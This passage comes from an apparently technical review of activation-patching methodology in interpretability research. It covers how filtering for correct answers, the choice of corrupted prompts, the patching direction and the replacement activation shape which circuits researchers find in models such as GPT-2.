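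In this mixture, unlike in a set filtered for correct answers, the guesses and the answers about invented people did not have to be correct. Saynova and colleagues therefore don't offer it as proof that the earlier averages came from such a mixture, but it does show that one average can hide several mechanisms. For GPT-2 XL, a small neural network given only the patching effects correctly identified which of four kinds of prompt they came from 72% of the time, where chance is 25%. (The fourth kind was ordinary text with no fact to complete.) The kind of prompt is thus an effect modifier, and filtering for correct answers doesn't control the mix of kinds.

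A stricter filter gives a cleaner result, but that result applies to a narrower population. The exact-recall set for GPT-2 XL has 1,322 prompts, but they express only 191 different facts. Findings from it apply to well-known subjects and to facts that the model gives under several wordings. Within each set, results still differed between high- and low-probability predictions, so the paraphrase test did not produce uniform groups.

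How researchers define confidence also matters. The paraphrase test uses the model's answers to other wordings, whereas a minimum logit difference selects directly on the quantity that the heads produce. In the model with two heads, moving the cutoff from 0 to 2 would raise each head's mean contribution from 0.56 to 1.32. Dropping pairs with a small clean-corrupted gap selects in much the same way. If researchers worry that confident and unconfident answers come from different mechanisms, plotting the effect against confidence is usually better than choosing a cutoff.

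### Whether circuits reproduce a model's errors

If the same mechanism produced a model's right and wrong answers, a circuit that explains the right ones should also reproduce the wrong ones. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested this by splitting the prompts by whether the full model answered correctly. In each group they measured agreement, the share of prompts on which the circuit gave the same answer as the model. When the model was wrong, the circuit had to give the same wrong answer to count as agreeing.

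The experiments used three groups of tasks. The first was IOI, where GPT-2 small chose between the two names in the prompt and was wrong on 884 of 100,000 prompts. In the second, a small four-layer transformer chose the next argument name in a Python function's documentation from 14 candidates and was wrong on 3,536 of 10,000 prompts. The third group came from MIB and consisted of school science questions and subtractions, in six combinations of model and task.

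Zhang and colleagues tested the manual IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues and circuits from three automated methods. ACDC tests connections one at a time and removes those whose removal hardly changes the output, EAP-IG estimates the effect of each connection from gradients, and Edge Pruning learns which connections to switch off. The table shows the agreement when averages replace the activations outside the circuit. For the last two columns, Zhang and colleagues compared each prompt the model got wrong with one it got right with about the same confidence.

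| IOI circuit | Correct prompts | Errors | Correct prompts, matched | Errors, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 99.5% | 15.2% | 94.9% | 14.8% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.1% | 11.3% |
| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% | 81.9% | 42.4% |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.0% | 11.1% |

There are only two names to choose from, so a circuit that doesn't reproduce one of the model's errors must give the right answer. The manual circuit answers correctly on about 85% of the prompts the model gets wrong, which makes it more accurate on IOI than the model it is meant to explain. The usual faithfulness score, based on the average logit difference, was 0.956 and does not show this. The circuit's agreement with the model over all prompts would be 98.8%, and reproducing every error would raise that by less than one percentage point.

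Models tend to have smaller margins, the gap between the two highest logits, when they are wrong, so a small difference between circuit and model could flip the answer. To control for this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a correct prompt whose margin was within 0.1 of the error's. They found partners for 805 of the 884 errors, and on IOI the difference in agreement between correct prompts and errors remained large. Margin mattered more on the science questions. One circuit for Llama-3.1 8B agreed with the model on 80.0% of the correct prompts, but on only 46.7% of those with matched margins, compared with 54.9% of the errors.

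On the docstring task, under the same replacement by averages, the manual circuit agreed with the model on 77.1% of correct prompts and 35.8% of errors. The EAP-IG circuit agreed slightly more often on errors (69.4%) than on correct prompts (65.6%). Poor agreement on errors is common in circuits but not inevitable.

Filtering does not explain these results, because the prompts that Zhang and colleagues used to find circuits included the model's errors. Errors made up 135 of the 13,000 IOI prompts, 1,027 of the 3,000 docstring prompts, and between 4.9% and 41.1% of the prompts in the MIB settings. The three automated methods also aimed to match the model's output, whether or not it was correct. Gemma-2 2B was wrong on 38.4% of the harder science questions used for discovery, yet a circuit with 1% of the connections reproduced 80.3% of the model's correct choices and only 54.4% of its errors.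 So dropping the filter does not by itself produce a circuit that reproduces the errors. The study also does not measure how much harm a filter does, because it does not compare circuits found with and without one.

Its closest evidence on that question is a follow-up with ACDC on IOI, in which Zhang and colleagues gave the errors half of the total weight. Agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, and agreement on correct prompts fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. With 500 errors and 500 correct prompts, agreement was 44.2% on errors and 91.4% on correct prompts. The mix of prompts changes which circuit the method finds, and keeping only correct answers is the extreme case. But errors make up only 1% of the IOI prompts, so removing them would probably change little.

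Zhang and colleagues also looked for what the manual circuit was missing by searching for attention heads, at particular token positions, that would restore the errors while preserving the correct answers. They added 63 of these head-position combinations. On 26,000 new prompts with 225 errors, agreement on errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct prompts fell from 99.34% to 98.93%. Random additions of the same structure reached at most 41.3% agreement on errors. Shifting the circuit's output towards the subject's name reached 20.4% with the same drop in agreement on correct prompts, so the additions do more than make the circuit err more often. The drop may be slightly larger, since agreement on correct prompts fell by 0.85 points in a later check on 5,200 prompts.

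Some of the added heads carry information about the object in the sentence. On a prompt that ends "Courtney gave a bone to", GPT-2 small wrongly answers "Courtney", and the manual circuit answers "Sara". When Zhang and colleagues replaced the object information in the added heads with information from the word "snack", the answer became correct on 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. The choice of object shouldn't matter in IOI, and a circuit can explain the model's correct answers without including the object's influence.

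### Sound and faulty mechanisms in the same model

Rai and colleagues found a similar competition when they gave seven models unfinished lines of Python, such as "print(str(str(245", which needs three closing parentheses. Each model has a separate token for each number of closing parentheses from one to four, so the task is to pick the right token. All the models were almost perfect when the answer was one or two. GPT-2 Large was right 88% of the time on three and never on four, and GPT-2 XL failed every prompt that needed three or four.

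Rai and colleagues converted the output of each attention head and MLP neuron directly into logits to see which tokens it favoured. They called a component a sound mechanism if it reliably favoured the right token across several numbers of parentheses, and a faulty one otherwise. Most of the accurate components worked for only one number of parentheses, and many raised the logits of wrong tokens along with the right one. But head 30.0 in CodeLlama-7b was almost always right on all four numbers, and did better than the whole model.

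They then multiplied the outputs of the most reliable heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Amplifying ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% on both three and four parentheses. The same heads worked for every number of parentheses, so the gain did not come from always pushing towards the longest token. This suggests that the model already had heads that could identify the right answer, and that other components outweighed them.

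Patching only on prompts the model answers correctly could not have found this. Rai and colleagues also used patching to look for circuits, but they skipped cases the model never got right, because filtering left no clean prompts. The model may still have the mechanism for such a task even if a study reports no circuit.

When a model succeeds on only part of a task, filtering for correct answers can also make a faulty component look reliable. If half the prompts need three parentheses and half need four, GPT-2 Large gets only prompts that need three right, so only those pass the filter. A head that always pushes towards three parentheses would then help on every remaining prompt, even though it hurts on half of the original set. Rai and colleagues avoided this by finding a separate circuit for each number of parentheses.

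All the prompts for a given number of parentheses share one template and differ only in the three-digit number, and Rai and colleagues say that such synthetic data may exaggerate the benefit. GPT-2 Small still did poorly on four parentheses whichever heads they amplified, and they could not identify why. Amplifying a head also shows what it can do at greater strength, which is not quite the same as what it does in an ordinary run. Still, in both the IOI and parentheses results, some errors come from components that work against the right answer. These are the components that a study of correct answers is most likely to miss or misjudge.

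### Running and reporting the excluded prompts

Researchers can keep the benefits of a filter and still measure its bias. The procedure adds little to the cost of a study:

1. State the filter exactly. "Correct" can mean that the right answer beats one chosen wrong answer, that it beats a list of candidates, or that it comes first in the whole vocabulary. State also whether the rule applies to the corrupted prompts.
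2. Count what it excludes, separately for each template or type of prompt. An overall figure of 20% could hide one template that has disappeared altogether.
3. Run the same patches on the excluded prompts, or on a random sample of them. The answer words in the logit difference should follow the same rule in both groups. If researchers switch to whichever wrong answer the model gave, the two averages measure different things and the bias formula no longer applies.
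4. Report the groups separately, with the number of prompts in each.
5. Combine them using the shares they have in the target population.

For the fourth step, Zhang and colleagues recommend fixing the groups by the full model's answers before testing any circuit, then reporting agreement in both groups at several circuit sizes. They advise against reporting only the gap between the groups, because it can shrink when a circuit gets worse on prompts the model answers correctly. When there are more than two possible answers, they also suggest reporting how often the circuit gives any wrong answer on prompts the model gets wrong. This distinguishes circuits that make different errors than the model does from circuits that answer those prompts correctly.

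When errors are rare, a random sample contains too few of them to be useful. Zhang and colleagues solved this for IOI by testing the circuits on all 884 errors but only 10,000 of the 99,116 correct prompts. To restore the original proportions, each correct prompt then needs a weight of about 9.9 and each error 1.

Researchers can use the same arithmetic to estimate the average effect in another population. In the earlier example, the effects were +1 on correct prompts and −2 on errors, which gave an average of 0.4 with 20% errors. With 40% errors, the average would be 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.2, so the head would be harmful on average. This assumes that the effect within each group stays the same. It may well change if the new prompts are harder or use other templates, and researchers would have to patch a sample of them to find out.

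## Building the pairs: what the corrupted prompt changes

Activation patching traces only the difference between the clean and corrupted prompts, so what researchers change in the clean prompt determines which components they can find. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can find components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not components that represent that the answer should be a country. To find how a model selects which attribute to supply, researchers need a different pair, such as one prompt whose answer is the Colosseum's city and another whose answer is its country.

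A pair can also change something by accident. Components that respond to the accidental change may then look like part of the mechanism.

### Which names to change

There are several ways to change the standard IOI prompt, because it contains two names and repeats one. The table adapts a list by Heimersheim and Nanda to the clean prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which is shortened to "Mary and John … John".

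| Corrupted prompt | Right answer | What differs from the clean prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob … Bob | Alice | The names, but not their pattern |
| Mary and John … Mary | John | Which name is the answer, and its place in the sentence |
| John and Mary … Mary | John | Which name is the answer, but not its place |
| Mary and John … Alice | None | Whether a name repeats, and which name comes last |
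| Alice and Bob … Charlie | None | All the names, and whether one repeats |

Zhang and Nanda showed that the choice of corrupted prompt changes which heads patching detects. They first changed only the second mention of the subject, as in "Mary and John … Mary". They denoised one head at a time, measured the logit difference, and detected the S-inhibition heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 but missed the name movers 9.6 and 10.0. They then kept the second mention and replaced the other two names at random, as in "Alice and Bob … John". This time they detected all three name movers and no S-inhibition heads.

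Zhang and Nanda suggest that different corruptions trace different information, and the known circuit may explain how. "Alice and Bob … John" doesn't contain "Mary", so restoring an S-inhibition head can redirect the name movers but gives them no "Mary" to copy. Restoring a name mover brings "Mary" back directly. "Mary and John … Mary" contains both names, and the clean and corrupted runs differ in which one the name movers attend to. One S-inhibition head can influence several name movers at once, so it probably has a larger effect than most single name movers. A head counted as detected only if its effect was two standard deviations from the average head's, so the missed name movers may still have had some effect.

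Many studies use only one corruption. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark includes eight corrupted versions of each IOI prompt, but it scores circuits using only the version with three unrelated names. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) uses the same corruption for six variants of the task. A shared corruption makes methods easier to compare, but it also makes them miss the same effects. For instance, replacing the names leaves the object in the sentence unchanged, so patching between the two prompts cannot reveal the object's influence. The object contributes to some of GPT-2 small's errors through heads that the manual circuit lacks.

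### What multiple-choice pairs isolate

The same problem arises with multiple-choice questions. Mueller and colleagues corrupt these by relabelling the options, for example from A, B, C and D to 1, 2, 3 and 4. The question and the text of the options stay the same, so the model works out the answer in largely the same way in both runs. Wu and Barez (2026) argue in *Query Circuits* that circuits found this way mainly contain connections for matching an answer to its label, and few for recalling facts or relating the question to the options.

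Wu and Barez instead keep the options and replace the question with "Which is the most possible answer?", so only the clean run gives the model a specific question to relate to the options. This argument follows from how the pairs are built, and they did not test it by finding circuits with both corruptions on the same questions.

Their own corruption, which removes the question, doesn't always remove the behaviour either. They report examples from MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions, for a small Llama model. On one marketing question, the probability of the right option exceeded the average probability of the wrong ones by 0.96. Without the question, the margin was still 0.53, perhaps because the model prefers certain option positions. On another, the margin rose from 0.17 to 0.39 when they removed the question. Anyone patching the second pair would be looking for components that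 restore the right answer in a corrupted run that already favours it more than the clean run does.

### Noise and token replacement

Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting a prompt: adding random noise to the subject's name, as Meng and colleagues did, and token replacement, which swaps the key words for similar ones. They built 145 pairs of factual prompts, with the same number of tokens in both prompts of a pair. One pair was "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" (baseball) and the same sentence about Don Shula (football).

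GPT-2 XL gave the correct answers to these prompts an average probability of 49%, compared with 27% on the 1,000 prompts of Meng and colleagues, so the paired facts were ones the model recalled better. Requiring a suitable partner for each prompt can filter the facts further. That filtering cannot explain differences between noise and replacement here, because Zhang and Nanda used the same facts for both.

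They restored several neighbouring MLP layers at a time, at the last token of the subject. With noise, the effects peaked clearly around layer 16, consistent with the results of Meng and colleagues. With replacement, the peak was hardly visible. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with replacement.

Part of this gap may come from what each method holds constant. Wagner and Shula are both sports figures, so components that encode only that fact have similar activations on both prompts. Noise can destroy that information as well as the particular sport, and restoring the MLPs brings both back. The higher peak under noise might then partly reflect general knowledge about the subject.

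Replacement sometimes gives sharper results than noise. When GPT-J did simple addition and subtraction, the effects of MLP layers were up to four times more concentrated with replacement, while for multiplication the two methods gave nearly the same results. Zhang and Nanda also tried sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", which GPT-2 small should complete with a number above 45. The two methods picked out mostly different heads, and only the heads found with replacement fitted earlier circuits for the task.

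On IOI, how closely noise and replacement agree depends on the output measure. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the subject's second mention and used the logit difference, noise detected the same heads as replacement, plus head 3.0. For this measure, the choice of names to corrupt mattered more than the choice between noise and replacement. With two other measures, noise missed heads 8.10 and 9.9 and made head 0.10 look harmful, although Wang and colleagues had found that head 0.10 helps.

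Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms by putting it into states that did not occur in training. On clean IOI prompts, the name movers' attention to the correct name averaged 0.58. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second mention of the subject with the other name, the attention pattern stayed the same, with the names' roles reversed. When they instead added noise to the second mention, the name movers' attention was 0.26 to the correct name and 0.21 to the subject.

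This split is weak evidence of disruption, because a model whose mechanism still works would also show little preference for either name if noise hid which one repeats. In a more convincing test, restoring the values of the S-inhibition heads closed the whole clean-corrupted gap after replacement (1.04 of the gap) but only about half of it after noise (0.49). If noise had only removed the information about the repeated name, restoring these heads should have worked about as well in both cases.

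Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative and do not claim that results from noise are illusory. Heimersheim and Nanda say the results are highly sensitive to the amount of noise, because a model can still recover the right answer when there is slightly less of it. Token replacement is the better default, partly because a reader can see what changed. Noise is still an option when there are no similar words of the right length.

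### Accidental differences

Changing one word in a prompt can alter more than one property. In "The key to the cabinets", the verb must agree with "key", and the plural "cabinets" is a distraction. If a researcher changes only "key" to "keys", the subject becomes plural, but the two nouns also now match in number. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) avoids this by changing the distracting noun as well, which here would give "The keys to the cabinet". The nouns still differ in number, but the second noun has changed too. No corruption can change the number of "key" and keep both the number of the other noun and the relation between them. The researcher has to decide which of these matters less, or use both kinds of pair.

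The factual pairs of Zhang and Nanda also contain accidental differences. One pair asks for the continents of Schreckhorn and Afghanistan, so its prompts contrast a mountain with a country as well as Europe with Asia. Such a difference distorts the average much less if it varies from pair to pair. Suppose a head responds only to whether a prompt is about sport. Patching it raises the logit difference by 0.5 when only the clean prompt is about sport, and lowers it by 0.5 when only the corrupted prompt is. If both cases are equally common, the mean effect is zero. If the sport prompt is the clean one in nine out of ten pairs, the mean is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the head looks like part of the mechanism.

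*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) measured how much such an imbalance harms steering, a related method that adds a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Researchers often compute this vector by subtracting the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on another. In an experiment with ten concepts, one standard method scored 0.565 when the examples had their natural mix of topics. When about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics, the score fell to 0.306, and the vector pointed mostly in the direction of the topic. Removing that direction from the vector brought the score to 0.583. Patching doesn't use such a vector, so the size of the loss may differ, but any set of contrasting prompts could have the same imbalance.

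Sorting prompts by whether the model answers them correctly can produce an imbalance too. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes the problem for the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another (entailment) or conflicts with it (contradiction). Suppose entailments make up a share p of the model's successes and q of its failures, and successes and failures are otherwise alike. If μ_E and μ_C are the mean activations for the two labels, the mean for successes minus the mean for failures is

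[pμ_E + (1 − p)μ_C] − [qμ_E + (1 − q)μ_C] = (p − q)(μ_E − μ_C).

With p = 0.8 and q = 0.1, the result is 70% of the difference between the labels, and it does not reflect how the model succeeds. The result is zero if the successes and failures have the same mix of labels. A patching study that took clean prompts from the model's successes and corrupted prompts from the model's failures would also need to match the mix of labels.

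### When different contrasts give the same mechanism

In *CircuitSteer*, Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) tested how much a circuit depends on the contrasting prompts. They used a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses an activation as a small number of active features. They linked features in different layers if both were active on the same prompt and pointed in similar directions, and kept the links that were more common on prompts showing the behaviour than on contrasting ones. They used the features in the resulting circuits to steer Gemma-2-2B away from toxic text and sycophancy (here, agreeing with the user's stated opinion).

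In most of the comparison, the prompts showing the behaviour stayed the same and only the contrast set changed. Overlap in the table is the number of links shared with the original circuit, divided by the number found in either circuit. Reduction is how much steering lowered the score for the unwanted behaviour.

| Contrast set | Toxicity: overlap | Toxicity: reduction | Sycophancy: overlap | Sycophancy: reduction |
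|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 0.167 | 1.00 | 0.070 |
| New sample of the same kind | 0.82 | 0.191 | 0.20 | 0.014 |
| Wikipedia text | 0.36 | 0.170 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| General web text | 0.07 | 0.118 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Both sets of prompts redrawn | 0.43 | 0.175 | 0.22 | 0.073 |

For toxicity, the overlap fell to 0.07 with general web text, but steering worked only somewhat less well. Even redrawing both sets from the original data reduced the overlap to 0.43, so 0.43 is a more realistic baseline than 1.00.

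For sycophancy, the method failed completely when the contrast set was unrelated text. Saadatinia and colleagues explain that the sycophancy prompts were multiple-choice questions and the unrelated text was not, so the contrast could not separate sycophancy from the format. But format can't be the whole explanation, because a new sample of the same kind also cut the reduction to 0.014. The study built these circuits from features that are active together, without any patching, so it shows how a contrast set can matter but not how large the effect is in a patching study.

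Low overlap between two circuits doesn't by itself show that they work differently. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used patching to find 75 circuits in five Pythia models for copying a word from earlier in a sequence. They varied only how common the words were in the training data. The circuits contained different connections, but connections specific to one frequency range also helped on the others. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared across most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a check, they trained small transformers to use two different rules, and the same tests detected the difference.

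The best evidence that the choice of corruption may not matter much comes from models of proteins. These models predict missing amino acids, the units that make up a protein, much as language models predict words. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) studied proteins in which a segment occurs twice. They hid one amino acid in one copy, which the model could fill in from the other. They then corrupted the other copy in four ways: shuffling its amino acids, masking them, replacing them all with similar ones, and replacing half with very dissimilar ones.

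Replacing amino acids with similar ones gave the smallest circuits, and the other corruptions recovered most of the same components. Circuits found with one corruption were comparably faithful when Pomerants and colleagues tested them with another. Of the neurons found by replacing amino acids with similar ones, 83% were also found by shuffling. Pomerants and colleagues conclude that the corruption affects the size of the circuit more than the underlying mechanism.

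However, all four corruptions damaged the same segment, so they removed much the same information. This is more like comparing noise with replacement on one name in IOI than comparing changes to different names. Pomerants and colleagues also kept only sequences on which the model did well and the corruption changed its prediction, which may have made the results look more alike. Their finding therefore suggests that circuits can survive different ways of removing the same information, but doesn't show that they survive when the researcher removes different information.

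### Checking the pairs and comparing corruptions

A study can make its dependence on the corrupted prompts visible in five steps:

1. List what each type of pair changes and what it keeps. The list should cover the answer, the position of key words, the number of tokens, the topic and the format. For each accidental difference, count how often it falls on the clean side.
2. Check that the corruption works. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, distinguishes corruptions that change the right answer from those that preserve it. Changing "Mary and John … John" to "John and Mary … John", for example, leaves "Mary" as the answer. Pairs like this are useful for testing whether a finished circuit is robust, but not for finding what determines the answer. The toolkit also removes pairs whose tokens do not line up. Researchers should report how many pairs such checks remove.
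3. Apply the same corruption where it should not matter. Pomerants and colleagues corrupted a control segment at the same distance from the copy with the hidden amino acid, but on its other side. This did much less damage to the model's predictions, which suggests that the repeat mattered and not just any disturbance nearby.
4. Find circuits with several corruptions. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes for exploring what each component does, and a broad set that varies everything the proposed circuit depends on for confirming it. The templates should stay the same during the comparison, because *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that they also change which circuit appears.
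5. Test every circuit with every corruption. Pomerants and colleagues divided each score by that of the circuit found with the corruption used in the test. This prevents a corruption that is hard for every circuit from looking like a failure to transfer.

If circuits work equally well with one another's corruptions, differences in their components are weak evidence of different mechanisms. If a circuit works only with its own corruption, it may contain just part of the mechanism. For example, a circuit with only the IOI name movers would probably fail on the pair "Mary and John … John" and "Mary and John … Mary", because the S-inhibition heads outside the circuit would carry the corrupted signal and make the name movers attend to "John". In that case, researchers could combine the circuits found with different corruptions and test the combined circuit with every corruption.

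## Choosing the direction of patching and the replacement activation

After choosing prompt pairs, researchers still have to decide which run to patch, what to replace the original activation with, and how much of the network to replace at once. Each choice can change which components look important, even when the prompts stay the same.

### Two indirect effects

Write Y(r, m) for the output measure when a component takes its activation from prompt m and everything that bypasses the component comes from prompt r. Let 1 stand for the clean prompt and 0 for the corrupted one, so that Y(1, 1) is the ordinary clean run and Y(0, 0) the ordinary corrupted run. Denoising copies the clean activation into the corrupted run:

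denoising effect = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0).

Noising copies the corrupted activation into the clean run. If we count the effect as a drop, so that a helpful component scores above zero, then

noising effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0).

Both are indirect effects in the sense of mediation analysis, but they hold the rest of the model at different prompts. Subtracting one from the other gives

noising − denoising = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(0, 0).

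The right-hand side is the interaction between the component and whatever bypasses it. This interaction is zero only if the component adds the same amount in both settings.

Pearl used the term "natural indirect effect" for the quantity that denoising measures, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow later statisticians in using it for the noising effect.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is limited by how much the component's activation differs between the two prompts, how much the bypassing signal differs, and how strongly the later layers curve between these values. The interaction would vanish if the later layers were linear. Noising and denoising should therefore agree best on pairs of very similar prompts, and in GPT-2 small they do. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the rank correlation between the heads' average effects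 under noising and denoising was 0.996. On IOI, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when three unrelated names replaced them. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was only 0.15.

Even when noising and denoising agree, they may both miss relevant components. When the replacement activations came from prompts with the names swapped, none of the four induction heads in the IOI circuit ranked among the top 26 heads under noising. When the prompts used unrelated names instead, one of those induction heads, head 5.5, ranked second.

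The formulas also show how a filter can affect the two directions differently. Keeping only pairs where the model answers the clean prompt correctly selects for high values of Y(1, 1), which appears only in the noising effect. Requiring a correct answer to the corrupted prompt selects for low values of Y(0, 0), which appears only in the denoising effect. If the four outputs vary partly independently, filtering on the clean prompts tends to raise the average noising effect relative to the denoising effect, and filtering on the corrupted prompts tends to lower it. With no interaction, the two effects are equal on every pair, so any filter changes both averages by the same amount.

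### Components that need a partner or have a substitute

Suppose two components, A and B, work in parallel. Each is on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run, and the output is 1 for the right answer and 0 otherwise. The table shows three ways the output might depend on them.

| Output rule | Neither on | Only A on | Only B on | Both on | Denoising A | Noising A | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
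| Needs both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Either suffices | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Each adds half | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Suppose an output depends on two components, A and B. If it needs both, switching on A in the corrupted run (denoising) has no effect because B is still off. If either is enough, switching off A in the clean run (noising) has no effect because B is still on. The two directions agree only when the contributions of A and B add together. Heimersheim and Nanda compare the first two cases to AND and OR gates, and recommend noising for finding AND structures and denoising for finding OR structures.

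An AND structure can also run across layers. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. When the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising finds the head, the neuron and the vectors of both words. Denoising finds only the neuron, because its clean activation already includes the effect of the head's output. A component with a large denoising effect may therefore be where the necessary information is combined, while the components that produced this information show no effect.

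The OR case is an old problem in the philosophy of causation. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives the example of Suzy and Billy throwing rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause. Mueller calls this overdetermination and distinguishes it from preemption, in which one rock arrives first and the other would have broken the bottle otherwise. Removing single components can miss redundant causes of both kinds. In 2024 Mueller knew of examples of preemption in large language models but no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination, because components with similar roles usually add to one another's effects.

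Mueller endorses using both noising and denoising, but even using both can miss components. Suppose the output needs A and at least one of B and C. Denoising any single component has no effect, and noising one component at a time reveals only A. To find B and C, a researcher has to noise them together, or denoise one of them together with A. The IOI circuit may have roughly this shape, with the S-inhibition heads corresponding to A and the several heads that can supply the name corresponding to B and C.

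### Backup heads and self-repair

The IOI name movers are the standard example of components with substitutes. When researchers disable them, other heads make up for most of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives a simple way to estimate it. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired about 0.3, and the noising effect is 0.2.

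Head 9.9, the strongest name mover, ranked first under denoising but twelfth under noising when Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested 1,000 IOI pairs with unrelated names in the corrupted prompt. Its denoising effect was 2.575, but an interaction of −2.281 reduced its noising effect to 0.294. Four backup name movers ranked between 4th and 12th under denoising and between 15th and 128th under noising.

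Denoising missed other parts of the circuit. Noising ranked all nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads in the top 26, but denoising ranked only one of them that high. These heads help signal that a name repeats, which is of little use in a corrupted run that contains neither "Mary" nor "John". A researcher who kept only the top 26 heads would therefore leave out a different part of the mechanism depending on which ranking they used.

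Only some of the backup name movers behave like the substitute in the OR case. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured each head's noising effect before and after ablating the three name movers. The effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 for head 10.2, as expected of a backup, but changed by at most 0.02 for heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0. The negative name mover 10.7 changed more, from lowering the logit difference by 1.25 to raising it by 0.27. *Copy Suppression* (2023) likewise attributes 39% of the self-repair after ablation of the name movers to the two negative heads, so much of what looks like backup comes from negative heads lowering the logit difference less.

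Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this opposition is there all along and that ablation merely releases it. They varied an upstream component's activation gradually, on a scale λ that runs from +1 (its clean value) through 0 (halfway) to −1 (its value on the contrasting prompt). If later components switched on only after a loss, their contributions should stay flat and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues instead found roughly straight lines,

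contribution = a + γλ,

with a negative γ for components that oppose the upstream signal. With a = 0.1 and γ = −0.4, for example, a component contributes −0.3 in the clean run and +0.5 after a full swap. Someone who compared only these two runs might conclude that the component had been recruited to help.

The main experiment used four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. Of 81 later neurons and other small units, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were negative. Lines fitted to three values of λ predicted the results at two intermediate values fairly well. On IOI, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the rule, all with negative slopes. These results make a sudden switch unlikely for most of the units tested, although other smooth curves might fit as well as a line. Ahmad and colleagues kept only pairs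 on which the model judged both statements correctly, so the slopes could differ when the model makes mistakes.

Noising understates the original component's contribution whether backups switch on or stop opposing it, so the distinction matters little when choosing a patching direction. Heimersheim and Nanda note that compensation is usually incomplete (around 70% in one earlier study), so noising an important component often still has a visible effect.

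### Asymmetry in a study of temporal preference

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of Qwen3-4B that determine whether it prefers a small reward soon or a large one later. They first estimated patching effects from gradients, which is faster than patching every component. For the residual stream, denoising pointed to layers 17 to 22 and noising to layers 26 to 35. They suggest that the model builds up the information in the middle layers and is most vulnerable to corruption in the late ones.

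They then ran the actual patches on 71 pairs, rather than using the gradient approximation, and the division between middle and late layers largely disappeared. Denoising the residual stream had a growing effect from about layer 20 and restored nearly the whole behaviour from layer 24 onward. Noising was also highly effective in those later layers. The original split was probably due in large part to the gradient approximation, which can be inaccurate when the output responds nonlinearly.

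Noising the attention output of layer 24 still had the larger effect, removing about 0.56 of the clean-corrupted gap, roughly 0.39 more than denoising it restored. This suggests that layer 24 depends on information from elsewhere that is still corrupted when researchers restore only that layer. Rios-Sialer and colleagues call the difference a "redundancy gap" and take it as a sign of redundant encoding, but redundancy in the usual sense, where another component can do the same job, makes the denoising effect larger than the noising effect.

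*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports another asymmetry, in a transformer that makes predictions from tables of numbers. On a simple arithmetic task, ablating the third head in each layer had the largest effect at layer 0, but restoring it had the largest effect at layer 6. The most damaging head to remove therefore need not be the most useful one to restore. These results do not show one head changing its role, because heads with the same number in different layers are separate components.

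### What to insert

In noising, the replacement activation usually comes from the matched corrupted prompt. Researchers can also use a value unrelated to that prompt, and they usually call this ablation.

| Replacement | What the researcher inserts | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | Zero has no special meaning for most components |
| Mean | The component's average over a set of prompts | The average may be a value that never occurs |
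| Resampled | The component's activation on another prompt, often chosen at random | It brings in information about that prompt |
| Optimal | The constant that best preserves the full model's output | Researchers must fit it, and it depends on the task and prompts |

Zero ablation removes all the information a component provides, including information that is the same on every prompt. Mean ablation and resampling remove what varies within the set of prompts and leave shared information largely intact. For instance, if every prompt in the set should be completed with a name, the replacement activation can still carry that information. The set of prompts therefore helps define the task, much like the corrupted prompt does.

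A mean activation can be unrealistic even when all the activations being averaged are normal. Mueller repeats an example from Neel Nanda in which the joint activations of two neurons lie on a circle, so their mean is at the centre, where the joint activations never fall. Resampling avoids this problem but may give later layers misleading information from a different prompt.

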